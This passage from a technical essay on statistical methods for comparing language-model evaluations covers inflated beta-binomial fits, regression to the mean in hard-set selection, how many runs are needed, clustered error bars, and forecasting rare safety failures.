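A statistical model can make this correction when the middle isn't flat. It assumes that a share q₀ of items has p = 0, a share q₁ has p = 1, and p follows a beta distribution on the rest. A beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and can be flat, humped or U-shaped. The chance of c successes in n runs on a random item is then

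P(c) = (1 − q₀ − q₁)B(c), plus q₀ if c = 0, plus q₁ if c = n

where B(c) is the chance of c successes on an item from the beta part. *Zero & N-inflated overdispersed binomial models for sum-constrained Poisson count processes* (2014) uses this formula for the number of boys in families of eight children. The evaluator chooses the values of q₀, q₁ and the beta distribution's two parameters that make the observed counts most probable.

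Five runs are hardly enough for this fit, because they give only six possible counts for estimating four numbers. A strongly U-shaped beta distribution can also look like the lumps at 0 and 1. No practical number of runs will separate p = 1 from p = 0.9999, so "always" means that failures are too rare for this test to detect.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted only the beta part, without the lumps. Their fit predicted pass@k at large k better than earlier methods did when checked against 10,000 runs per problem. They also gave the hardest problems the most runs. For pass@4, their formula for the ideal allocation puts the most runs on items with p near 0.125. Swapping successes and failures in that formula gives the allocation for pass^4, which puts the most runs on items with p near 0.875. However runs are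 divided among items, both models should get the same number on any given item.

The corrected totals are more trustworthy than the label on any one item. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) illustrates this with coins. Suppose many coins are flipped twice each, and a quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once each way. Nearly all the coins must then be fair, although we can learn almost nothing about any one coin from two flips. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019), when there are many more coins than flips of each, the error in the fitted distribution shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of flips per coin, while the error in a plain histogram of each coin's observed share of heads shrinks only with the square root of that number.

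### A real table of moves

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) reports such moves for a model trained to turn business problems into code for an optimisation program. The base model and the trained one each attempted 93 hard problems eight times. Eight problems left "never" and three entered it, while six entered "always" and none left it. No problem went straight from "never" to "always".

The net gain is five problems for the ceiling and six for the floor, but the evidence for the floor gain is stronger. If training had changed nothing, a split at least as uneven as the ceiling's eight to three would still occur in about 23% of such tests, and one as uneven as the floor's six to none in about 3%.

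### The selection trap

A test built from a model's past failures can show a gain even when the model has not improved. Suppose a model passes each of 1,000 items with probability p = 0.9. It fails about 100 of them in one run, and the evaluator keeps those 100 as a hard test. The model's recorded score on that test is 0%, but the same model, or a new release that is no better, will score about 90% on the next run. This is regression to the mean, in which results chosen for being extreme tend to be closer to average when measured again.

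The data from *SLAI T-Rex-V2* contain an example with successes instead of failures. The developers made the hard set by removing 38 of 131 problems, which the base model and two others had all solved in a screening pass. The reported averages imply that the base model solved those 38 problems in only 66% of its eight later runs, and the trained model in 87.5%. Compared with the screening result of 100%, training would seem to have done harm. Compared with the rerun, it helped by 21 points. (Changes to the settings or the problems after the screening may explain part of the drop from 100% to 66%.)

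Rerunning the old model removes the luck but not every kind of bias. Suppose the old model always fails one set of 10 items and the new model always fails a different 10. If the test contains only the old model's failures, the new model will score 100% and the old one 0% on every rerun, even though they are equally good overall. The choice of items therefore shouldn't depend on either model's results.

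If a panel of models chose the items, the evaluator can check how much that affected the scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, contains items that had tricked models on a panel of five. It recalculated scores using only the items that would have qualified without a given company's model on the panel. The grammar scores of OpenAI's and Google's models shifted by −0.014 and +0.022, respectively, relative to other models, less than the sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04.

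The same problem arises when a developer tests several versions of a new model and reports the best one. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting by score selects for favourable noise as well as ability. The developer therefore needs fresh runs of the chosen version before comparing it with the old model.

Fresh runs can also confirm changes on individual problems. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning and found 33 problems that it had solved early in training but not at the end. The final model then failed to solve any of them in up to 2,048 more attempts each. It solved each of 33 matched problems, which it had solved at both points, within 64 attempts. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the losses. But in the original test, the final model never gave a readable answer to the lost problems, so it may have stopped following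 the required format rather than lost the ability to solve them.

### How many runs

If a model fails an item at a rate f, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − f)^n, or roughly e^(−fn), which falls to 5% when fn is about 3. So n runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 300 such runs, and ruling out 0.1% takes 3,000. The approximation is too pessimistic for very few runs, but even by the exact formula, six runs without a failure, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, rule out only rates above 39%.

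The bound applies to whatever the runs sampled. Three hundred runs of one item bound the failure rate on that item, while one run on each of 300 randomly chosen items bounds the average failure rate on items of that kind and gives very little information about any one of them.

Comparing two low failure rates takes many more runs. Miller gives a formula for the number of items, n, needed to detect a difference of δ between two models' averages:

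n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

K is the number of times each model runs each item. The σ² terms are the average variance between runs of the same item, and ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' success probabilities. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose the old model fails 2% of the time and the new one 1%. The number of items needed depends on how those failures are spread.

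| Where the failures fall | Items needed with 1 run each | Items needed with 20 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all items | about 2,300 | about 120 |
| Old model always fails 2% of items, new model still fails half of those | about 780 | about 780 |
| Each model always fails its own unrelated set of items | about 2,300 | about 2,300 |

If failures are random, the evaluator needs about 2,300 independent runs per model and can get them by running 120 items 20 times each. When a model fails the same items every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra mostly did, rerunning an item only repeats the first result, so the evaluator needs many different items.

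In intermediate cases, the value of repeated runs depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC). R runs of an item give as much information as R/(1 + (R − 1) × ICC) separate items. At the median ICC of 0.74 that Zhou and colleagues found for code problems, five runs give as much information as about 1.3 items. New variants of an item add more because their results are less correlated. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues report correlations within families of 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models, so a family of four variants gives as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 unrelated items.

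Writing and checking an item usually costs far more than running it. Zhou and colleagues calculate that when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run, five runs per problem gives the most precise average for a fixed budget. Sorting items into the three groups takes more than five runs per item. A sensible compromise is to run every item 20 times, then do a few hundred fresh runs with both models on the items that seem to have moved and on matched controls.

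### Error bars

The evaluator should group all the runs and wordings of an item together when calculating a margin of error. The simplest method is a paired test, as suggested earlier for the two Astra versions. It treats the difference between the models' average scores on each item as one observation. With N items, the standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of those N differences divided by √N.

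In the invented example, each item that enters the "always" group counts as +1, each that leaves it as −1, and the rest as 0. If the groups were known exactly, the floor gain would be 14 ± 5.6 points and the ceiling gain 5 ± 3.6 points. Comparing the two totals without pairing the items would widen the margins to ±9.6 and ±7.4, too wide to rule out chance as the cause of the ceiling gain.

Intervals for the corrected totals from a fitted statistical model require a bootstrap. The analyst draws 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps each item's wordings and runs together for both language models. The analyst then refits the statistical model and records the gains. After repeating this at least a thousand times, the analyst takes the middle 95% of the recorded gains as the interval.

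Items that share a passage or belong to one family should stay together. Miller found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, performs paired and clustered comparisons.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bayesian estimates, which combine the results with a prior assumption about which success probabilities are likely. If that assumption treats every success probability as equally likely, c successes in n runs give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). For five successes in five runs, the estimate is 86% instead of 100%, which is a reasonable guess about an item when nothing else is known.

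That starting assumption works better for estimating the average than for estimating the floor. If a model always solves every item, its estimated success rate on each would be only 90% after eight runs. The model with lumps does better because it estimates the starting assumption from the items. In the invented example, an item that the old model solved in all five runs has a 91% chance (100 out of 110) of being a true "always" item.

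Hariri and colleagues' intervals also account only for random variation between runs, so they apply to the tested questions and not to new ones. Hariri and colleagues suggest using an older version's results as the starting assumption for a newer one. That may help to rank models with fewer runs, but here it would pull the new model's estimates towards the old model's and shrink the difference the study is meant to measure.

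### Failures too rare to see in a few runs

The floor problem is especially acute in safety research, because one bad reply in a thousand can matter. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models 90 safety prompts, first with three runs each and then with up to 100. Every model had fewer prompts without a failure in the longer test. More runs would have that effect on any model that sometimes fails, so the failure rates are more informative than the comparison. But the rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. One model failed between 2.5 and 11 times as often as another, depending on whether incoherent replies and failures to refuse were included.

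Broadwater found that average failure rates settled after 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That many runs is enough to estimate an average, but a prompt that never fails in 50 runs could still have a failure rate of 6%. The calculations also assume that runs are independent, and Broadwater warns that shared server conditions could make the stated uncertainty too small. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a companion paper, describes much the same experiment, so it isn't separate confirmation.

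Running the same prompts more times cannot reveal failures on prompts that are not in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures. They estimate the probability, p, of an unwanted behaviour for each test prompt and take the ten highest values. On the scale −ln(−ln p), the highest values rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for one class of behaviours were within a factor of ten of the true value.

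Developers can use such a forecast to anticipate a behaviour that will probably appear once millions of people use a model. But the forecast is based on just ten prompts and depends on users' prompts resembling those in the test. Precision of a factor of ten is also far too coarse to show whether a new release has halved the risk.

### What the psychometric methods add

Item response theory provides a scale of difficulty that neither model has influenced. The evaluator can use it to predict how many items would enter "always" if the gain were uniform. This prediction has to be made by simulating the same number of runs per item as in the real test, because an item whose probability of success rises from 0.90 to 0.99 will often look like a new "always" item. A fitted lapse rate can summarise the failures on easy items, but it cannot replace checking the answer keys or running the items again.

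Before the main study, researchers can use person-fit statistics to find surprising failures in old single-run results. These failures suggest which kinds of item to write more of, but the statistics cannot replace the repeated runs.

Test–retest statistics help decide whether to use the budget for more runs or more items. In Zhou and colleagues' data, two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the ICC on the other half to within about 0.1 on average, which is close enough for that decision. Splitting the variance further shows whether wording or luck causes more of the inconsistency. But these statistics describe each model's results as a whole, so two releases can have the same ICC while failing different items. Only the table of moves shows which items the new model gained and which it lost.
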